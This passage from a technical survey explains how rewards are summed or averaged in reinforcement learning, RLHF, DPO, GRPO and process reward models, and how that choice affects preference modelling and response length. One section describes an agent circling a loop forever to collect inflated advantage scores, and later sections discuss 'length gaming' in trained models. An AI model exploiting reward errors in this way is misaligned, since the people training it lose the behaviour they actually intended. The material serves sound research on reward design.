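Each side is the *marginal gain* of v, the value v adds to the visits already made. Room A's marginal gain is 1 on the first visit and 0 on the second.

*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) introduced reinforcement learning with rewards that have diminishing returns. Many of its tasks involve coverage. In one, a drone surveys a gorilla sanctuary in Cameroon and should cover the areas with the most nests, but it gains no new information by flying over the same nests again. In another, an agent collects fruit and gets no reward for exceeding the quota for each kind.

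Adding the set of rooms already photographed to the state makes the sum correct again, as adding the flavours already eaten did in the meals example. But each room doubles the number of possible sets, so ten rooms give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states and twenty give more than a million. The agent also has to learn what to do in each combination of memory and location.

Prajapat and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, not even 1%, in every problem of this kind. This is true even if nothing is random and the problem is *tabular*, meaning that we can list all the states in a table. The result concerns the worst case as problems grow, so a computer can still solve a ten-room problem by brute force.

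The problem is hard because the robot has to move between rooms. If it could jump to any room, it could always take the photograph with the highest marginal gain, and a 1978 result guarantees that this greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. In a real building, going to the best nearby room may take the robot away from a wing full of good rooms.

### Learning from marginal gains

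Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, SubPO, is a *policy gradient* method, which runs the policy many times and makes an action more likely if the steps after it went better than expected. SubPO measures how well those steps went by adding up their marginal gains. For A then B, the gains are 1 and 0.6, and for A twice they are 1 and 0. Like the history-based rewards in the previous section, the gains sum to the value of the whole path, so SubPO still optimizes the true goal. Unlike the greedy rule, it also credits an action for gains that come much later.

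In its simplest form, SubPO trains a policy without memory, which chooses actions using only the current state and time step. This is enough in principle when nothing is random, since the robot can follow a fixed schedule such as A at step 1 and B at step 2. When outcomes are random, a policy without memory can do much worse than one with memory. Suppose a coin flip decides which room the robot photographs first, and the robot then returns to the hall and picks a room for its second photograph. A robot with memory picks the other room and always gets 1.6, while a robot without memory does best by picking A, which gives 1.0 or 1.6 with equal probability and averages 1.3.

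The experiments compared SubPO with memory, SubPO without memory, and an ordinary agent that got the full reward for every repeat. In the gorilla survey, the ordinary agent hovered over one dense area. SubPO without memory did as well as SubPO with memory and needed less data. Memory helped slightly in the fruit task, where one move in ten was random. It helped more in a building with two rooms joined by a corridor. Without memory, SubPO mostly explored one side, although a fixed schedule could have covered both.

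SubPO also learned to drive a simulated car around a track with 13 turns and to walk a four-legged robot across new ground, because both tasks rewarded covering new area. The ordinary agent learned to stay still, since staying still earned full reward at every step. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that a different additive reward could have trained the car, so these comparisons show that rewarding marginal gains works but don't rule out additive rewards.

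### When a guarantee is possible

SubPO has no guarantee in general, but Prajapat and colleagues found guarantees for two cases. In one, every state has an action that usually leads straight to it from any state, so the robot can more or less jump between rooms. The policy must also depend only on the time step. Under these conditions, a specialised gradient method achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best value, and any gradient method that converges achieves at least half.

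The other guarantee depends on the *curvature* c, which is the largest share of its value that a visit can lose because of other visits:

c = 1 − the lowest value of (marginal gain of v) / (value of v alone)

A sum has a curvature c of 0. If the policy is a table rather than a neural network, SubPO achieves at least 1 − c of the best value that any policy can reach, including policies with memory. In the two-day meals example, chocolate falls from 1 to 0.3, so c is 0.7 and the guarantee is 30%. A repeated photograph loses all its value, so c is 1 and the guarantee is 0%. SubPO therefore has no useful guarantee on pure coverage tasks, which were the main motivation for the method.

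### A series of ordinary problems

*Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) allows the value of a path to be any function of the states visited and the times of the visits. This includes synergies, where visits are worth more together than separately. For example, when an agent designs a molecule, an atom might be valuable only alongside certain others.

Their method starts with any path and finds fixed rewards that give this path its correct value and never overstate the value of any other path. It then solves the resulting ordinary problem to get a new path, and repeats. When nothing is random, each new path is at least as good as the last.

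Suppose the robot's current plan is to photograph A twice. The method lists the visits in the plan, followed by all other possible visits, and rewards each visit with its marginal gain over those before it in the list:

| Visit, in order | Reward |
|---|---|
| A at step 1 | 1 |
| A at step 2 | 0 |
| B at step 2 | 0.6 |
| B at step 1 | 0 |

These rewards correctly make A then B the best plan. But if we swap the last two visits, B earns 0.6 at step 1 and nothing at step 2. No plan then beats visiting A twice, so the method can get stuck. De Santi and colleagues do not fix the order, and choosing it greedily did better in some of their tests.

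For submodular values, one round of the method already achieves at least 1 − c of the best value. The guarantee is weaker for synergies. For these, De Santi and colleagues define a similar curvature k, the largest fraction by which any item is worth less alone than with everything else. The method can lose up to (2k − k²)/(1 − k) of the best value, which is 45% for k = 0.2. Once k is above about 0.38, this bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

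The method did better in practice than these bounds guarantee. On grids with 400 states, it beat the best policy for a simple sum in all three tasks, including two where the bounds guaranteed nothing. But it requires a known model of the environment, which SubPO doesn't, and it must solve a whole planning problem in every round.

### Pruning and short memories

Calculating marginal gains can be slow on long paths. Before each update, *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (Anand, Banerjee and Ali, 2025) discards states that add little to the others. Each round of pruning removes about 65% of the states still under consideration. With the walking robot, the agent covered 2,636 units of ground, less than 1% more than the 2,612 covered with SubPO.

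The gains were larger in some discrete tasks, such as 77.4 against 54.5 in a task on a graph. But repeat visits kept adding reward in that task, so its reward was additive and the improvement can't come from handling diminishing returns better. It is also unclear whether the method saves time. The experiments compare rewards and the stability of training. Anand and colleagues calculate that building the graph for pruning takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states on the path.

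An agent may need to remember only the last few steps if old visits gradually stop mattering. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies drones that monitor traffic. When a drone looks at a road, the value of looking again drops to zero and then recovers as the information goes out of date. After ℓ steps, a share 1 − exp(−βℓ) of the value has returned.

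If the drones remember the last m steps, visits older than that can reduce the gain from a new one by at most a share exp(−β(m + 1)), which is 14% for β = 0.5 and m = 3. The best joint policy with this memory then achieves at least 86% of the best possible value. Finding it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of drones, so Zolfimoselo and colleagues plan for one drone at a time, which lowers the guarantee to 46%. A longer memory raises both percentages, but each extra step multiplies the number of histories the planner must consider.

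If roads never recover, β is 0 and only the first visit counts, as with the photographs. Forgetting even the earliest visit can then make a worthless repeat seem as valuable as a first visit, and no memory shorter than the whole episode gives any guarantee.

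## Human comparisons of short clips of behaviour

So far, each step's reward has been known. In RLHF, developers infer the rewards from people's choices between pieces of behaviour. To do this, they must make an assumption about how people judge a sequence of steps, usually that people add up the rewards of the individual steps.

### The original experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this assumption to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually taking three to five seconds per comparison. Training followed the usual RLHF stages, and people kept comparing clips of the agent's new behaviour as it learned.

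The reward model gives every step a reward r, which people never see. The Bradley–Terry formula then takes the sum of these rewards over each clip:

P(A over B) = exp(Σr(A)) / [exp(Σr(A)) + exp(Σr(B))]

Researchers call Σr(A) the *partial return* of clip A, because it covers only part of an episode. If the steps of A have rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and those of B have 1, 1 and 0, the partial returns are 3 and 2, and the formula predicts that a person will pick A 73% of the time. The formula has no discount factor, so using it amounts to assuming that people don't care when rewards occur within a clip.

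With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight robot tasks. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Comparing single frames would have avoided summing rewards over each clip, but Christiano and colleagues found that it would have required many more comparisons.

The formula assumes both that people ignore what would happen after the clip and that they add up what happens inside it. Christiano and colleagues tried to make the first assumption true by telling raters to judge only events they saw. Even so, in the racing game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. This helped the agent, which outscored one trained with a standard algorithm on the game's own points.

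### Judging by regret

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives. In clip A it drives two steps towards the destination, and in clip B it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts an even split, but most people would surely pick A.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar example to argue that people judge clips by *regret*, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V\* be the value of a state if the agent acts perfectly from then on. When nothing is random,

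regret(A) = V\*(start of A) − [Σr(A) + V\*(end of A)]

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(B) − regret(A)]))

The van starts with a value of −5. Clip A ends three steps from the destination, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The model now predicts that 98% of people will pick A.

When outcomes are random, the regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where Q\*(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps, and it measures the quality of decisions, not luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but its regret is positive because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

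This difference affects what a developer can learn. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. People who always pick the higher partial return will rank the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if the prize is above 10, so a developer can't tell from these choices which action is better. People who judge by regret would prefer the risky action if the prize is 11, even in a clip where it lost, and the safe action if the prize is 9. In practice people are inconsistent, which helps the partial-return model because the developer can infer how far apart the sums are from how often people pick each clip.

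A second problem remains even with inconsistent choices. Adding the same constant to every step's reward raises the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal it. But if the van earns +1 per step instead of −1, its best policy is to avoid the destination forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes, though they did so because the end of an episode can reveal what the task is.

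### What people chose in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks add or subtract a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

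The clearest evidence against the first claim comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Among these pairs, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, so they were considering something beyond the rewards in the clip.

Regret also predicted the choices better overall than partial return did. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These errors are roughly equivalent to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%, so neither model predicted individual choices well.

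With training sets of about 20 to 90 choices, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With several hundred choices, both models led to near-optimal driving. However, Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model led to driving worse than random.

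The study doesn't test the second claim, because regret is also a sum over steps. Both models fit the general formula

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Σg(A) − Σg(B)]))

where g is the reward of a step in one model and minus its regret in the other. A better fit for regret is evidence about what people add, if they add at all.

### Summing advantages as if they were rewards

The formulas have the same form, so the same training procedure works for both. The result depends on how people chose. If they judged by regret, the "reward model" learns each action's *advantage*, which is the negative of its regret. In any state, the best action has an advantage of 0, and every other action's advantage is negative.

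In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved that an agent that maximizes the sum of exact advantages still acts optimally, even though each advantage already includes the action's effect on the future. The highest possible total is 0, and an agent gets it only by always taking a best action. The discount factor no longer matters, because the best future total is 0 from every state.

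Using advantages as rewards can even make learning easier. An advantage equals the true reward plus a difference in a potential, V\*, and adding such differences never changes the best policy. The immediate reward then shows which action is best, so the agent doesn't have to discover distant consequences. In simulations on 100 small grids, agents learned faster from advantages than from the true reward.

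The danger comes from errors in the learned advantages. Suppose the best action scores 0.1 instead of 0 in each of four states that form a loop. Each lap then adds 0.4 to the total, so an agent that maximises the total will circle forever instead of making its delivery. If all the scores are slightly too low, every extra step lowers the total, and the agent may end the episode when it should continue. Choices between equally long clips don't prevent such errors, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the difference between the clips' totals.

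An agent can avoid the problem by picking the action with the highest advantage at each step, without summing advantages across steps. Knox and colleagues compared this approach with summing in 1,080 runs on small grids, using computer-generated choices based on regret. The two approaches performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the highest total that any loop could earn correctly predicted which approach would do better.

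Summing also becomes safer if the training clips can continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This gives the scores a fixed reference point, and it moved the best action's score closer to 0. Knox and colleagues suggest that these results explain why the partial-return model works so well despite describing people poorly, but they warn against relying on it because a bias towards or against ending the episode often remains.

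The distinction between reward and advantage has mattered less for language models. Annotators usually compare single responses, so each "clip" contains one action, and developers train the model to maximise that response's score without adding scores from later turns. The code is the same whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The distinction would matter if developers started adding scores over a whole conversation.

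### Teaching people to follow the formula

Developers could also change how people choose so that their choices fit the formula better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They compared each group's choices with those of a control group:

| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
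|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes | Slightly, but not significantly |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" So the wording alone can change what a reward model learns, though the effects were small and each group had very few people.

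Calculating regret is tiring, which may be why regret training failed when the game changed. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already fitted regret better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

Following the formula more closely didn't always produce better rewards. People who learned to calculate partial return followed it, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving than those learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what partial return can reveal. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

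### Guessing what comes next

The regret model assumes that people know the best way to act, which is unlikely when they need an AI system's help. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead propose that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

Σr(A) + V(end of A)

V is the person's own estimate of future reward, which can be wrong. Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step towards the left edge, and another shows two steps that bring the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge, near the treasure, may pick the first clip. A regret model based on the real map, and on the assumption that the person knows that map, will then imply that the person values the left edge for itself. The bootstrapped model can attribute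 the choice to an error in V and still give the correct reward r.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both sets of choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster from pairs of clips that ended in the same state, because V then cancels out.

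The model also works if people do judge by partial return, since V can be 0 everywhere. However, no human data supports the model. Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards can include anticipated rewards. But in the experiment where this seemed to improve on the true reward, a computer made the choices by adding up the rewards inside each clip, so the result isn't evidence that people look ahead.

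Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose an account of human preferences that falls between partial return and regret. They assume that people judge a clip by adding its discounted rewards to a rough estimate of the reward the agent will get later if it keeps behaving the same way. People therefore have to extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching, but they don't need to know the best behaviour. SP3O trains the policy without a reward model. It inverts the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the share of people who prefer a clip into a difference in value.

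This makes clip length important. In a longer clip, people see more of the rewards and have to guess less. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in their estimate of the future keeps 96% of its weight in a clip of 5 steps but 61% in one of 50. But people can make fewer comparisons of longer clips in the same viewing time, which makes the results noisier. In tests with a simulated running robot, the best length increased with the total viewing time, as expected from this trade-off.

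At the longest time horizons, SP3O beat three rival methods in all three robot tasks with at least one clip length. The preferences were again simulated, and the estimate of the future was the reward the agent went on to receive. The experiments therefore show that SP3O can work if people judge clips this way, but they don't show that people do.

### Do people add what they see?

All of these models still use a sum. Marklund and Van Roy prove that their formula follows from two axioms, but one of them is that a sum of rewards represents people's long-run preferences.

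A sum can express some of Christiano and colleagues' instructions to raters that look incompatible with adding. For example, in a task where a robot arm had to stay close to a target, they told raters that being near for a while and then far was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If the penalty is the square of the distance, distances of 0 and 4 give a total penalty of 16, while 2 and 2 give only 8. The instruction does rule out a sum that is linear in distance.

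Psychology provides stronger evidence that people don't judge an experience by adding up its moments. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed painful. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. If every painful second counts against a trial, the longer one has the worse total, so adding can't explain their choice. Kahneman's explanation, the *peak-end rule*, is that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one.

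This evidence concerns memories of pain, not AI training data. People comparing clips usually see two of equal length, so ignoring duration wouldn't matter, but giving extra weight to the worst or last moment would. A preference for clips that end well is especially hard to interpret, because it could come from the peak-end rule, from expecting a good ending to lead to a good future, or from both.

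Researchers could test these explanations directly by showing people two routes from the same starting point to the same junction, both followed by the same continuation, and then repeating the comparison with a different continuation. Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return all predict that people will prefer the same route both times, because everything the clips share cancels out. If people's preference reversed, no sum of fixed scores for each step could explain it.

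The closest evidence from AI training is indirect. Changyeon Kim and colleagues' *Preference Transformer* (2023) gives each step a reward that can depend on earlier steps, and learns how much weight each step should get. Trained on human choices between clips of simulated robots, it produced better behaviour than models with Markov rewards, which ignore earlier steps. We would expect this if people don't simply add up the value of each step, but a more flexible network might also do better for other reasons, such as picking up information that a single state leaves out.

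## Token sums and the length of responses

For a language model, the steps are tokens. The model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far, and the logarithm of a whole response's probability π is a sum over its tokens:

log π(response) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + … + log π(last token)

If the three tokens in a response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability of the response is their product, 0.09. The logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09.

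This sum is an identity, so it requires no assumptions about what makes a response good. It always holds because each term can depend on everything before it, just as history-dependent rewards can add up to any utility. Training introduces assumptions when it compares responses of different lengths, whose sums have different numbers of terms.

### Preferences without a reward model

The last stage of RLHF, which weighs the reward model's score against a penalty for drifting from a reference model (usually the starting model), has a known best policy. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for r gives

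r = β log [π(response) / π_ref(response)] + c

where c depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share the same c, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore put the log-ratios straight into that formula and train the policy on people's choices, without a reward model or any reinforcement learning. This is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

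The log-ratio times β is DPO's *implicit reward*. By the identity above, it equals the sum of β log [π(token) / π_ref(token)] over all tokens in the response. If β is 0.1, a token that is twice as likely under the trained model as under the reference model adds 0.07, and one that is half as likely subtracts 0.07.

People judge only whole responses, so it is unclear whether a single token's term means anything. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. It proves that under the best policy a token's term equals its true reward plus a difference of potentials, V\*(text after the token) − V\*(text before it). When the terms are added up over a response, all the potentials cancel except the prompt's, which both responses share. DPO can therefore represent any per-token reward, in the sense that its terms imply the same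 choices and the same best policy as that reward. Each term is an advantage rather than a reward, as in the delivery game when people judged by regret.

In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's token terms changed noticeably at both errors and barely elsewhere, although the people whose choices trained it had never marked individual words. This is a qualitative result from a few examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

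### Longer responses have more terms

Suppose every token in two responses has a term of 0.1. A response of 50 tokens scores 5 and one of 100 tokens scores 10. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the longer one 99% of the time, even though both have the same mean per token. If every term were −0.1, it would predict the same preference for the shorter one. The sum is the average term times the number of tokens, so between responses with the same average, it favours the longer one only when that average is positive. On text that the trained model writes, each term averages at least 0, because the model tends to pick tokens that training has made more likely.

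Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that preferred responses were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in a dataset of conversations, and 8% longer in a dataset of summaries. But after DPO, the model's responses were about twice as long as those in the data. A weaker penalty for drifting from the original model made them longer still.

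The token sum can't be the only cause. Models trained with ordinary RLHF also become much more verbose than their data would suggest, even though the reward model gives each response a single score. Park and colleagues attribute the verbosity to extrapolation, in which the model produces responses of lengths that people never compared, and nothing in the data corrects its scores at those lengths.

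Rafailov and colleagues saw something similar with beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps those with the highest summed log-probability. Keeping five improved the model's win rate by 10–15%, but keeping more made the responses far longer and lowered the win rate.

Park and colleagues keep the sum but subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward. In the training formula, this gives a preferred response a lead if it is longer than the rejected one. With α = 0.01, an extra 100 tokens give it a 1-point lead. Length alone then accounts for a 73% chance of winning, so training on that choice changes the model less. At matched lengths, the penalised models' win rates were nearly 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries. The judge, GPT-4, is biased towards long responses, but that bias is unlikely to explain the gain.

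*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) replaced the sum with a mean. A response's score is β times its average log-probability per token, with no reference model, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's by a set margin. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of general helpfulness, without making responses much longer. Because SimPO also removed the reference model and added the margin, the mean may not account for all of the improvement.

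Taking the mean also involves an assumption, because the effect of an extra token depends on the tokens already there. If ten tokens have an average log-probability of −1, adding ten predictable ones at −0.2 raises the average to −0.6, while adding ten informative but surprising ones at −2 lowers it to −1.5. This may partly explain why, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), dividing by length reduces length gaming but can hurt instruction following. The guide reports that the plain sum is still more common in production, and suggests that the sum penalises verbosity because every log-probability is at most 0. But DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so its terms can be positive, and Park and colleagues measured the opposite effect.

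### GRPO and the division by length

The same choice arises when a computer can check the response, for example by comparing a final answer or running tests on code. A reward of this kind is a *verifiable reward*. The standard way to train on it is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and each gets an advantage:

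A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If one response in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. These values are rough estimates of the advantage from the previous section, and every token in a response gets the same value.

GRPO multiplies the advantage by each token's ratio of new to old probability, then averages the results over the tokens in each response and then over the responses. It also *clips* the ratios, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far.

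Averaging within the response divides the advantage by the number of tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a response of 100 tokens but −0.001 in one of 1,000, so training discourages each token of the longer response only a tenth as much. Among correct responses, training reinforces each token of the shorter ones more.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this helps explain why the responses of R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model, grew steadily longer during training. Many people had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues derived the gradient for a whole-response reward and found that neither the length nor the standard deviation belongs in it. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both and divides by a constant instead.

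They compared the two methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Responses got longer under both as rewards rose, so the growth wasn't purely an artefact. But only GRPO kept lengthening them after the improvement in reward had slowed, and Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were much shorter at similar accuracy. Dropping the standard deviation is unlikely to explain these differences, because dividing by it rescales every response to a question equally. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the drawback is noisier gradients.

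Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source versions of PPO, the older method that GRPO builds on. All five divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every text has the same number of tokens.

### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, objected to a different part of GRPO, its use of a separate probability ratio for each token when the reward is for the whole response. These ratios are especially noisy in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts ("experts") for each token. In one such model, about 10% of the experts used for a given response changed after every update.

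GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response and clips whole responses. The plain ratio would depend heavily on length. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the ratio is about 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response. GSPO therefore takes the geometric mean of the tokens' ratios, which is 1.01 in both cases. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the geometric mean reduces noise but no longer corrects exactly for the change in the policy.

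GSPO trained mixture-of-experts models more stably than GRPO, and Alibaba used it for its Qwen3 models. The ratio may not be the reason for the greater stability, though. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared training with and without the ratio, keeping the clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

Taking the geometric mean also brings back the division by length, because the gradient of the mean log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' gradients divided by the number of tokens. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that GSPO made one vision-language model's responses shorter, while GRPO made them longer under the same conditions. They argue that GSPO clips away more wrong responses than correct ones, so correct responses dominate the updates, and that dividing by length favours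 the short ones among them. Adding harder mathematics problems stopped the shrinking, so the effect also depended on the data.

The proposed remedy multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, average accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 68% to 80%. Responses also became 63% longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

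Dividing by response length can be most harmful where good responses have to be long. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model lists the objects in crowded images, and finding about 500 of them can take more than 30,000 tokens. A response that stops early may be a tenth as long, so each of its tokens counts ten times as much. Early in training, the short responses were also more likely to have positive advantages, which pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. Dividing by a constant removes this bias.

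### Weighting responses or tokens equally

Another option is to average over all the tokens in a group at once, which gives every token the same weight, as in Dr. GRPO. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, popularized this rule. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes it as the standard loss in common software packages.

Suppose two correct responses have 100 tokens each and two wrong ones have 1,000 each, with advantages of 1 and −1. Averaging by response gives the correct and wrong pairs equal weight, while averaging by token gives the wrong pair 91% of the weight because it has 2,000 of the 2,200 tokens. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this a bias. But the exact gradient for a whole-response reward also gives every token of a long failure full weight. The problem therefore seems to be instability rather than a wrong target,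 because a few long failures can dominate an update.

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise. It averages over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong responses, and then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Model and training set | Average by response | Average by token | Compromise |
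|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The compromise finished first in three settings, but led by only 0.3 points in two of them. Of the two simpler rules, averaging by token peaked higher in three settings but finished lower in three. Huang and colleagues expect averaging by token to do better when response lengths vary widely, and averaging by response to do better when wrong responses are much longer than correct ones.

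### When a token sum is a claim about value

When the whole response gets a single reward, the sum over tokens gives each of the model's choices the same credit for one shared result. The gradient for a correct response of 1,000 tokens has ten times as many terms as the gradient for one of 100 because the model made ten times as many choices, not because the longer response is ten times as valuable.

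Dividing by length changes what the model learns to prefer. If half the group is correct and we hold the group's average fixed, training acts as if the responses had these values:

| Response | Value after dividing |
|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 |

A developer might want training to favour short correct responses over long ones, but hardly anyone would want it to favour long wrong responses over short ones. An explicit penalty per token, like Park and colleagues', favours shorter responses whether they are correct or wrong.

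DPO scores a response by adding up a term for each token. Each term can depend on the earlier text, so a model could learn that repetition adds nothing. If every token instead had a fixed score of 0.1, the second 50 tokens would add as much value as the first 50, even if they only repeated them. People's choices train only the totals of the responses they compare, so they provide little information about how the terms should add up in a response twice as long.

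Equal token weights also matter when responses share an opening. Suppose a correct and a wrong response have the same first 50 tokens, and their advantages are 1 and −1. With equal weights, the two updates to the shared tokens cancel, and training acts only on the tokens after the responses diverge. If the correct response has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 1,000, dividing by length leaves a net weight of 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009 on each shared token, which reinforces the opening only because the correct response was shorter.

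Sullivan and Koller proved a general version of this for the token average, assuming one update per batch. A shared opening gets the average reward of all sampled responses that begin with it, exactly as if someone had scored it as a separate step.

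## Grading reasoning step by step: the sum against the worst step

Developers can also use a *process reward model*, which reads a chain of reasoning and gives each step a score, often the estimated probability that the step is correct. Unlike a check of the final answer, these scores can show where a solution went wrong.

Developers first used these models to choose among finished solutions. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N solutions to one problem, the process reward model scores each step, and the solution with the best overall score becomes the answer. This requires a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one number.

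Suppose one solution has four steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two steps scored 0.8 and 0.8:

| Rule | Four steps | Two steps | Effect of adding a step scored 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.8 | 1.6 | Rises by 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.80 | Rises slightly |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.64 | Falls by 5% |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.8 | None |

The four-step solution scores higher than the other by the sum, but lower by every other measure. One broken step usually ruins a proof, however good the other steps are, so the sum seems to rank these two solutions in the wrong order.

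The sum has two problems. It lets good steps make up for a bad one, and it grows with the number of steps. The mean doesn't automatically grow with the number of steps, but it still has the first problem.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the scores' logarithms, so adding is not always wrong for reasoning. But in this sum a perfect step adds zero and a bad step subtracts a lot, so no number of good steps can make up for a bad one.

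### Selecting by the minimum, training on the sum

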